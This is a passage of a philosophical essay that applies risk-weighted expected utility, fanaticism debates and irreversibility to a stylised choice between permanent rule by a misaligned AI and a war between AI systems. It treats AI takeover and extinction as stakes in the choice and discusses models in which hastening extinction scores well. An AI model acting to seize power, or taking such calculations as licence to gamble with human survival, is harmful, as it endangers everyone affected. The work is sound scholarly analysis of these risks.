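One reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, replied that the main problem with maxipok is that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. People can't agree, for instance, whether to slow AI development or to continue and hope to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to MacAskill and Assadi's alternative, because predicting which institutions will make the far future 5% better is at least as hard.

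Another commenter defended maxipok as something rival countries could agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good argument when the threat is extinction, but a weaker one for the choice between conflict and unity, because governments that would readily agree to prevent extinction might not agree that a quiet life under an AI is nearly as bad.

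The most detailed objections came from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose forum posts are collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a mistake to call maxipok false, because a rule of thumb can't be true or false. Bostrom described it as "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion. Cotton-Barratt thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with realistic alternatives, and a single case where it fails, such as the world government, doesn't settle that.

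Cotton-Barratt also objects that the precise version of maxipok is much stronger than the original, and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. A stronger rule is easier to attack because it needs a stronger form of Dichotomy to support it. Cotton-Barratt says the research paper states openly that it replaces the original rule, but the forum summary makes this less clear. Even if some actions are better than reducing existential risk, people would need a practical way to find them before giving up maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi suggest several, such as encouraging moral reflection before anything becomes permanent, but don't show that pursuing these would do more good on average than following maxipok.

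These objections weaken the case against maxipok as a general guide. They do less to defend it here, where the numbers are already given and can be compared without a rule of thumb. A rule that ignores differences among catastrophes is most reliable when catastrophe is unlikely, and in this choice the probability of catastrophe is at least 95% whatever humans prefer.

Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most things that could permanently lead humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, so they would be existential catastrophes too. A unified AI order worth 2 fits this description. One worth 20 would be an exception, which Cotton-Barratt allows for. The weaker claim is a reason to expect permanent rule by a misaligned AI to be a catastrophe, but it doesn't help people decide how much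 risk of extinction they should accept to escape it.

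## How aversion to risk changes the answer

The illustrative conflict lottery has an expected value of 5.08, compared with 2 for the unified order, but it also has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If options should be ranked by expected value, someone who accepts these numbers and still refuses the gamble is making a mistake. Some philosophers think that refusal is rational. If they are right, even mild aversion to risk makes unity the better choice.

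### Two kinds of caution

People often turn down good bets because extra money matters less to them the more they have. Suppose the value of a sum of money is its square root. An even chance of £100 or nothing then has an average value of 5, the same as £25 for certain, so a person would rather have a guaranteed £30 than this gamble, even though it pays £50 on average. This person maximises expected value and is cautious only because money has diminishing value, not because of any special dislike of risk.

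The scale for humanity's future already allows for diminishing value, because it measures how good each outcome is, not how much land or energy humans get. If a second star system would add less than the first, the value of recovery should reflect that, and anyone who thinks 100 is too high can lower it.

Aversion to risk is a separate reason for caution, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks both equally likely. The second reserve has the higher average, 50, but it seems quite reasonable for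 her to choose the first to avoid the risk of seeing none.

A sceptic could reply that if Sheila prefers the 49, 100 species can't be worth more than twice as much to her as 49, or that she wants to avoid regretting an empty trip. This is hard to settle from a single choice.

### How the theory works

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known theory that permits Sheila's caution. It uses the same values and probabilities as expected value and adds the chooser's attitude to risk.

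To score an option, first put its possible outcomes in order from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst one, since the chooser will get at least that much. Then go up the list one outcome at a time. At each step, take the improvement over the outcome below and multiply it by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In the form that Mogensen (2024) uses in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, the score is

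u₁ + R(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ the value of the next worst, and p₂ the probability of getting u₂ or better. The risk function R turns each probability into a weight. It rises from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1.

If R(p) = p, the score is the expected value. For a risk-averse person, R is convex, meaning that its curve gets steeper as p rises, so an improvement that might not happen gets a weight below its probability. One example is R(p) = pⁿ with n greater than 1. When n is 2, an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, and one with a 10% chance gets 1%.

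Sheila's risky reserve scores R(0.5) × 100 and the safe one scores 49, so she should choose the safe one if n is more than about 1.03. At n = 1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate, the risky reserve is worth about as much to her as saving 35 species for certain.

There may be a limit to how cautious a reasonable person can be. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. That weighting would make R(0.5) one sixth, which corresponds to an n of about 2.6.

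### Scoring conflict and unity

Conflict has a 99% chance of avoiding the worst outcome, a 59% chance of bleak survival or better, and a 5% chance of recovery. Its score is therefore

−100 + 100R(0.99) + 2R(0.59) + 98R(0.05).

Unity scores 2 under any attitude to risk because its outcome is certain. The table shows the total weight given to each outcome of conflict.

| | n = 1 | n = 1.5 | n = 2 | n = 2.6 |
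|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on recovery | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Weight on bleak survival | 54.0% | 44.2% | 34.6% | 25.3% |
| Weight on extinction | 40.0% | 53.2% | 63.2% | 72.1% |
| Weight on worse than extinction | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Score of conflict | 5.08 | 0.51 | −1.05 | −2.03 |
| Score of unity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The preference switches from conflict to unity when n reaches about 1.26. Someone that cautious would value Sheila's even chance of 100 species at about 42 certain ones, which doesn't seem timid. Between n = 1 and n = 2, the score of conflict falls by 6.13 points, and 4.75 of them come from the shrinking weight on recovery, because risk aversion reduces the weight of unlikely improvements the most.

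Risk aversion also counts against a unified order if its outcome is uncertain. If the order has a 25% chance of causing extinction, roughly Greenblatt's figure for AI takeovers in general, the switch comes at about n = 1.35 instead.

### When bleak survival is worse than extinction

Suppose life under the unified order would be slightly worse than no life at all, with a value of −2. Conflict now looks much more attractive, since both recovery and extinction would be improvements. Extinction moves above bleak survival in the ordering, and the score of conflict becomes

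−100 + 98R(0.99) + 2R(0.45) + 100R(0.05).

Unity scores −2. Conflict scores 2.92 at n = 1 and about −1.74 at n = 1.5, so it is better at both values. At n = 2, conflict scores about −3.30, so unity is better. A person that cautious would choose a guaranteed future worse than extinction over a gamble that would probably turn out no worse.

The reason is the 1% chance of an outcome worth −100. At n = 1.5, the chances of extinction and recovery put conflict 1.72 points ahead of unity, and the 1% chance of −100 takes away 1.47. At n = 2, the gain shrinks to 0.66 and the loss grows to 1.95, so even a chance of about a third of 1% would cancel the gain.

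If the 1% outcome were ordinary extinction instead, conflict could never leave people worse off than a unified order worth −2, so no amount of risk aversion could make unity preferable. The table shows the value of n at which the preference switches.

| Value of bleak survival | With the 1% tail | With extinction in place of the tail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.42 | Never |
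| −2 | 1.56 | Never |

The argument for gambling when there is nothing to lose holds for any degree of risk aversion, but only if extinction is the worst possible outcome.

### An argument for hastening extinction

At any n above about 1.62, the original conflict lottery scores less than 0, the value of extinction. Someone who rejects conflict because of an n of 2 must also accept that certain extinction would be better than conflict, even though conflict gives a 59% chance of bleak survival or recovery. Many people will find that hard to believe.

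His argument is aimed at longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. He measures the value of a future as the total human happiness in it minus the total suffering, where one unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

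| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each charity can change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, a gain of about a billion happy years of life. At n = 1.5 the order reverses, and the Quiet End Foundation comes first.

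The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but at n = 1.5 its weight is about 3 in 100 million, compared with about 15 in 100 million for the miserable one. Misery therefore counts nearly five times as much as happiness on the same scale, so a longer future looks like a bad bet. With these numbers, the answer reverses at about n = 1.4.

The result depends on the assumed chance of a long miserable future. If that chance were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would again be better at n = 1.5. Nobody knows the chance that precisely. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude, and expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their view of ethics. It could just as well be a reason to reject risk-weighted expected utility.

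Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even very cautious people should not try to hasten extinction, because they could instead work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, a higher chance of a mediocre or happy future is better than a higher chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

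They also doubt that anyone could bring about human extinction peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the more realistic methods are violent. A great war, extreme climate change or a reckless race to advanced AI might leave survivors in a worse world, and so make long-term misery more likely. Similarly, someone who wanted war between AI systems as a way out of a miserable future might make such a future more likely.

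Those are good practical reasons not to act on Pettigrew's argument. But they don't remove the uncomfortable ranking in the model, where the painless option exists by assumption.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another odd result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia, worth −100, and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia, worth 100. A person with n = 2 considers this too risky for any planet. Humans could end their civilisation now, or wait to see whether they can reach a second planet and prevent civilisation there too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Ending it now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so this person should end it now and give up the chance to prevent a gamble they think nobody should take. Waiting scores worse because it adds a middling outcome, two empty planets, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the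 worst.

### The case for expected utility

The main defence of expected utility is a principle called independence. If two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this principle using a lottery with 100 tickets, in which the prize depends on the gamble chosen and the ticket drawn.

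| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, but prefer C to D. In each choice, both options give the same result on tickets 1–89. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. So under independence, anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

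Expected utility can't fit both common preferences, whatever values we give the three sums of money, but risk-weighted expected utility can. For example, if $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and n is 2, then B scores 1 and A scores 0.99, while C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.012. Allais's test is therefore evidence against the sceptic's view that diminishing value alone explains Sheila's caution. Regret could still explain the preferences, since someone who chose A and drew ticket 100 would know that they had given up a certain $1 million.

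The choice between conflict and unity can violate independence in the same way. Suppose people must decide in advance which future to aim for if they lose control of AI. They have a 90% chance of keeping control and reaching a future worth 100. At n = 1.5, planning for conflict scores 86.1 and planning for unity scores 85.7, so they plan for conflict. If they then lose control, conflict scores 0.51 and unity scores 2, so they wish they had planned for unity.

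The 90% chance of a good future changes their preference even though it doesn't affect what happens after a loss of control. In the advance plan, conflict raises the chance of the best result from 90% to 90.5%. Because R is steep near certainty, that extra half-point gets a weight of 0.71%, much more than the worst outcome's 0.15%. Once control is lost, the same chance of recovery is no longer added to the 90%, so it falls where R is shallow and gets less weight for its size.

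A defender of risk-weighted expected utility could say that people with good overall prospects can reasonably be bolder about the remaining risks. This is plausible for a person with savings who buys a lottery ticket, but it is less convincing here, because people who had already lost control would get no benefit from the good future they were once likely to have. An expected-value maximiser would choose conflict at both times.

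A related objection is that cautious people can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off for certain. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), an earlier version of Pettigrew's paper, discusses this. Sheila has a second trip to plan. She can again choose a safe reserve, where she will see 49 species, or a risky one, where she will see 100 if the migration *has* started and none otherwise. If she considers each trip separately, she plays safe twice and sees 98 species. If she had gambled twice, she would have seen 100, because exactly one of the gambles was bound to succeed.

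Pettigrew answers that if Sheila knows about both trips, she can plan them together and choose the two risky reserves. If she doesn't know, her loss counts against her no more than a loss that can happen to an expected-value maximiser who gets new evidence between two bets. This reply seems right. The objection also matters little for humanity, because there is no second war between AI systems that would go well exactly when the first went badly.

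### Whose attitude to risk should count

If different attitudes to risk can all be rational, somebody has to decide which one to use for a choice that affects everyone. Buchak proposes a Risk Principle, under which someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the "most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, she uses the principle to argue that the interests of worse-off people should count for more. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she applies similar reasoning to future people, whose attitudes we don't know, and argues for giving more weight to the worse consequences of climate policies.

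If the most cautious reasonable attitude has an n of about 2.6, the Risk Principle favours unity, because conflict scores about −2.0 and unity scores 2. It still favours unity if bleak survival is worth −2, because conflict then scores about −4.2 and unity scores −2.

Pettigrew supports a weaker version with an example about mountaineers. Eight climbers are roped together, and if their leader falls while continuing towards the summit, she will pull down the whole group. She has no time to consult them. She knows that all eight agree on how good or bad it would be to reach the summit, descend safely or be seriously injured, but that five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, although most would rather go on.

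He proposes averaging the risk attitudes of the people affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. He doesn't think the most cautious person should always decide. A government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people consider any such risk too great. He also doesn't think caution should take priority when nobody could be harmed, as when a traveller chooses between a city that will certainly be very good and one that might be wonderful or just good.

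The answer could depend on the size of that extra weight. If half of humanity is neutral about risk and half has an n of 2, conflict scores 5.08 for the neutral half and −1.05 for the cautious half. With equal weights, the average is about 2.02, almost exactly the same as unity's score. If the cautious half gets 60% of the weight, conflict scores 1.4 and unity is clearly better.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no good reason to give cautious attitudes extra weight. They suggest it would be fairer to average the attitudes equally, or to rank one option above another only if people with every reasonable attitude would prefer it. The second rule leaves the original lotteries unranked, because people with different reasonable attitudes disagree about them. If bleak survival were worth 20, everyone from the risk-neutral to the most cautious would prefer unity.

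They also think a simpler principle explains the mountaineering case, namely that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. The principle is harder to apply to conflict and unity, because nobody has consented to either. Compared with bleak survival, starting a war imposes a 41% risk of something worse, but compared with the freedom people had before they lost control, both futures seriously harm them.

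### Present and future people

Allais's gambles also raise a problem for respecting people's attitudes to risk. Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both prefer B to A and C to D. One policy gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok. Another gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok. Both prefer the first policy, but whichever ticket comes up, the two policies produce the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which.

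Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar case to argue that an impartial policymaker should be indifferent, and that people's preferences about risk therefore don't show what is in their interests. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) objects to Buchak's wider theory partly because it can override preferences that everyone shares. Mogensen thinks respect for Afryea and Beom-seok requires choosing the policy they both want. But someone who cares only about how good outcomes are has no reason to prefer that policy, so a utilitarian can't simply extend the theory to include respect for people's attitudes.

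Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker has to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, not the whole decision. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because the two policies score equally under every risk function, so the decision-maker could ignore what both people want and still claim to have respected their attitudes.

The idea of respect is even harder to apply to people who may never be born. Mogensen argues that someone has no level of welfare in a future where they don't exist, so we can't calculate a risk-weighted score for them. One way round this is to score each possible population separately and combine the results. But in one of Mogensen's examples, adding a person with a life worth living lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56, even though no one else is worse off.

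Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can change the attitudes it is supposed to respect. In one of their examples, a child born during a parent's turbulent twenties would grow up cautious but face a risky life, while a child born in the parent's stable thirties would love risk but have a safe life. Either child's attitude would have favoured the other choice. An AI ruler might similarly raise generations who valued safety above everything, so their approval would be weak evidence that unity had been the right choice.

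These objections are much weaker if the decision is about the people alive when it is made. Those people exist whatever happens next, so each of them has a score. If they all share the same fate and the same attitude to risk, adding up their separate scores gives the same answer as scoring their total welfare. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive can therefore still use those people's caution as a reason for unity. It is much harder to claim that unborn generations would have wanted the same.

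### Consent to a gamble with everyone's life

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the leaders of AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström argues that companies that keep building more powerful AI are risking the lives of eight billion people who have not agreed to it.

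Humans facing a unified AI order may have less to lose than the taxi passengers, but Häggström's point about permission still applies. A government or company that set AI systems against one another would be taking the risk for everybody, including people who would rather live quietly under an AI.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one decision at a time. If each new AI system had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. Similarly, each war in a series between AI systems could fall within the limit while the total risk was far above it.

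Asking everyone for permission also raises problems. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and one objector could force everyone else to accept bleak survival. If a majority could decide, some people would die in a war they had voted against. Häggström concludes that decisions of this size need democratic consent from a well-informed public, rather than the individual informed consent used in medicine.

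People who had lost control of AI might be unable to hold such a vote. They would have to hold it earlier, when risk-averse voters might choose a conflict world that they would reject after losing control.

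## Small chances of a very great good

Suppose a war between AI systems gave humans a one-in-a-million chance of recovery instead of a 5% chance, but recovery was worth 5 million instead of 100. If the lost probability went to extinction, the risk of extinction would rise from 40% to almost 45%. The expected value of conflict would still be 5.08, because a millionth of 5 million is the same as 5% of 100. An expected-value maximiser would therefore still prefer war to a unified order worth 2, although humans would almost certainly gain nothing from the war. Philosophers call this kind of preference fanatical, and many think a theory that recommends it must be wrong.

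### When a preference is fanatical

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives an exact definition. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that

a chance ε of V, with 0 otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must prefer a small chance ε of a large enough good V to a certain good v, since V only has to be larger than v/ε. If v is 2 and ε is one in a million, any V above 2 million is enough.

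Choosing the original conflict lottery isn't fanatical, because a 5% chance of recovery is about the same as the chance of throwing a total of three with two dice. If recovery is worth 100, expected value favours unity once the chance falls below 1.92%. The charge of fanaticism applies only to someone who thinks the real chance is far smaller and recovery is worth vastly more than bleak survival.

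Some people value the future that way. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century under a unified AI order, would total only 10¹⁷ lives in a billion years. If every life counts equally, war is worthwhile for any chance of recovery above 10⁻³⁵, even if it otherwise kills everyone. Giving bleak survival a value of 2 on a scale of 100 rules out this conclusion by assumption.

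A gamble is fanatical only if there is something to lose, and in Tarsney's example there is a great deal. People can either have hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice for certain, or take a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better and otherwise be annihilated instantly. Most would choose the guarantee, however wonderful the alternative.

### A series of reasonable trades

Such gambles are hard to refuse consistently. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the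 ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

The same trades could start from guaranteed bleak survival, with extinction as the result of losing. It would take about 13,800 of them to bring the chance of a good future down to one in a million. There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

- A reckless person accepts every trade and ends up preferring the war. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism.
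- A timid person refuses at some point, even though the next future would be enormously better and only slightly less likely.
- A person with non-transitive preferences thinks each gamble is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. Such a person can compare neighbouring gambles but has no clear way to choose from the whole list.

Risk aversion of the kind Buchak describes reduces the weight of a tiny chance but doesn't remove it, so it doesn't prevent recklessness. In the one-in-a-million lottery, a person with n = 2 gives recovery a weight of one in a trillion, but would still choose conflict if recovery were worth more than about 3.4 trillion.

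Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people often treat 1% as zero, their reluctance to fight for a one-in-a-million chance may be the same mistake. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that the gamble is worth taking.

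### Ignoring tiny chances

The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore impossible outcomes should have some tolerance and let them ignore nearly impossible ones too. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need some tolerance too, and so would each rule after it, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also wouldn't help here, because when there are only a few possible outcomes, it allows a threshold lower than the probability of the least likely one, so the one-in-a-million chance could still count.

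Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but we only live once, and nobody lives long enough to count on winning a one-in-a-million bet. Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable for selfish choices but less convincing for moral ones, because many people make moral gambles and some will succeed. For a choice between conflict and unity, Monton's argument seems stronger than Wilkinson allows, because humanity would make the choice once, and if it died out, nobody else's successful gamble would bring it back.

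Even so, a rule for ignoring small chances is difficult to write. Suppose the 5% chance of recovery consists of 10,000 equally likely ways for humans to regain influence. Each has a probability of one in 200,000, so someone who ignores anything below one in 100,000 would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. It applies the threshold to the total chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly, and uses the unlikely extremes only to break ties. With the same threshold, a 5% chance of recovery then counts in full and a one-in-a-million chance hardly counts. But close to the threshold, this method ranks a chance of saving one life above a very slightly smaller chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives.

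Ignoring small chances can also make people change their minds in a way that others could exploit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI, and conflict would then give them a 0.5% chance of a recovery worth 1,000. Suppose also that they ignore any chain of events with a probability below 0.1%. In advance, the chance of losing control and then recovering is 0.05%, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to switch their plan from conflict to unity. If they do lose control, the chance of recovery rises to 0.5%, which is above their threshold, so they pay another fee to switch back. They end up with their original plan and less money. If they keep control, they have still paid the first fee and gained nothing from it.

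Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, takes seriously the worry that very small chances of huge payoffs could determine what people do. But in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that people who round small probabilities down to zero should still be longtermists. Similarly, defenders of a unified AI order could not make their case just by discounting small probabilities. They would also have to show that the chance of recovery is small enough to discount.

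A further difficulty arises when an action only slightly changes an already substantial chance of recovery, say from 5% to 5.0001%. Tail discounting can still give that extra one-in-a-million chance its full weight. Tarsney credits this kind of problem partly to Kosonen. Someone who dislikes fanaticism might therefore want a broader rule, under which a large enough guaranteed improvement is always better than a small enough change in the chance of something better.

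Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. The proof works with any number of lottery tickets, but this example uses ten. Each ticket is worth 11 points if drawn, and exactly one will be drawn. In each trade, a different ticket loses 11 points and then all ten gain 1. The rule recommends every trade because it offers a guaranteed gain in return for a small chance of a large loss. After ten trades, every ticket has lost 11 points and gained 10, so the holder is certain to be 1 point worse off than at the start.

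Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt the middle position that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. They could then refuse to risk a war for a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, but they couldn't call others irrational just for disagreeing.

### Limits on how good a future can be

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. They find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A limit on value would explain this intuition, since the utopia might already be almost as good as the best possible future.

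A limit on how much a future can be worth also sets a minimum acceptable chance of recovery. If war leads only to recovery or extinction, extinction is worth 0, and no future can be worth more than 100, then war must bring recovery at least 2% of the time to match a bleak survival worth 2. If the limit is 1,000, the minimum is 0.2%. But survival under a misaligned AI may be worth almost nothing. If it is worth only a millionth of the limit, a one-in-a-million chance of the best future is enough to match it, and the limit hardly constrains the choice.

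The limit also makes the choice depend on things that seem irrelevant. If value has a single limit for the whole universe, human recovery could be worth very little because billions of civilisations in distant galaxies had already flourished. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, since those civilisations would make no difference to the people whose future was at stake. They also show that a limit can favour other long shots. In their example, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further improvements add little value. An act that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true can therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

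Wilkinson has a related objection. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million gamble when the safe option is worth 2 might accept it when the safe option is worth a thousandth as much. Multiplying every value by the same number could then reverse their choice, even though the relative values of the outcomes hadn't changed. They can avoid this by refusing the gamble however little the safe option is worth. But then, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, they must judge the higher chance of a good to be at least as good as the lower chance of another, however trivial the first good and however enormous the second.

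### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes replacing expected value with a weaker rule. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Under this rule, people must reject dominated options but may otherwise choose freely. Conflict doesn't dominate unity in the original lotteries, because unity is certain to reach a value of 2 and conflict has only a 59% chance of reaching it.

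This changes if people care about the total value of the universe and are very uncertain about the parts they can't affect. Suppose the value of those parts follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a high chance of extreme results, and has an even chance of lying within 100 points of its midpoint. The total then has a 50.6% chance of reaching that midpoint under unity and a 51.3% chance under conflict. Conflict also gives the total a better chance of reaching any other level, so it stochastically dominates unity. This is because the 5% chance of 100 points is more likely to decide whether the total reaches a given level than the 2 points that unity guarantees.

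For the one-in-a-million lottery, the background would have to be much more uncertain, with an even chance of lying within about 2 million points of its midpoint. Stochastic dominance can therefore support ordinary gambles and leave extreme ones optional. But it may require gambles more extreme than opponents of fanaticism would like. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets to make many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance compulsory. Someone who cares only about how humans fare can reject this argument, because their total wouldn't include life on other planets.

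Caring about the whole universe creates a problem for risk-averse people. Someone with n = 2 would choose unity if they knew the background value, whatever it was, but stochastic dominance could require them to choose conflict if they didn't know it. Wilkinson's "Indology objection", named after the study of ancient India, describes a similar case. A person who rejects fanaticism may have to take a risky gamble because they don't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know that any discovery about it would make them reject the gamble. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

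*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that fanatics have the same problem. One game gives a one-half chance of 2 points, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on. Its average value is infinite, but every prize is finite. A second, independent game gives one point more for each result, so a fanatic should prefer it. But once they learn its result, whatever it is, they will wish they had the first game, because that game is worth more on average than any finite prize.

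The principles behind Wilkinson's objection therefore contradict fanaticism too. Russell finds a similar problem in Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. If only the number of happy lives matters, a general rule that distant events never affect a choice is inconsistent with stochastic dominance. Narrower versions of both arguments can still support fanaticism, but the narrower principles are hard to justify without also accepting the general ones. Russell doesn't decide whether fanaticism is true and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

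The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it leads to paradox. This approach would let someone use expected value for a 5% chance of recovery and ignore it for a chance of 10⁻³⁵, but gives no guidance for the chances in between.

### A tiny chance of vast suffering

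The argument for fanaticism also applies to losses. Russell defines negative fanaticism as the view that any finite loss is worth accepting for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one. Russell thinks positive and negative fanaticism naturally go together, though not by logical necessity.

Suppose war also brings a one-in-a-million chance of a future so full of suffering that it is worth −5 million, and the chance of extinction falls by the same amount. The expected value of war then drops from 5.08 to 0.08, and unity is better. The same change would reverse the choice even if the chance of recovery were still 5% and its value 100. So a fanatic can't choose war just because a wonderful future is possible. The answer depends on which extreme is larger and more likely, and a difference in probability of less than one in a million can decide it. Unity might also carry a tiny chance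 of vast suffering, which the comparison would have to include.

An upper limit on value doesn't remove this problem unless there is also a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a lower limit, because additional years of a terrible life don't seem to become less bad. Someone who limits how good the future can be, but not how bad, may end up choosing between conflict and unity based only on each one's tiny chance of vast suffering.

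Infinite values make the calculation harder still. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. So if people who recovered from a war had any chance of achieving infinite value, and people under a unified order had none, a reckless person would have to prefer conflict. But if war might also lead to infinite suffering, its expected value is undefined and, as Tarsney notes, an expected-value maximiser can't compare it with any other option.

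## Which outcome can still be reversed

The illustrative lotteries treat every outcome as final, although people in bleak survival could later regain their influence, which extinction would make impossible. This is a reason to prefer unity. But if nobody can ever escape a unified AI order, entering it is also irreversible, and humans might do better to stay out of it for as long as they can. Economists have worked out how irreversibility should affect a choice, mostly by studying decisions such as whether to clear a forest or build a factory.

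### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can turn an ancient forest into farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, and it can't restore the forest. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, showed that comparing the two expected values can give the wrong answer. If the government waits, it may learn whether the forest contains a valuable medicine before deciding whether to clear it, but once the trees are gone it can't act on that information.

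Arrow and Fisher called this extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Let X be the value of taking the irreversible step later and Y the value of never taking it, both unknown today. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

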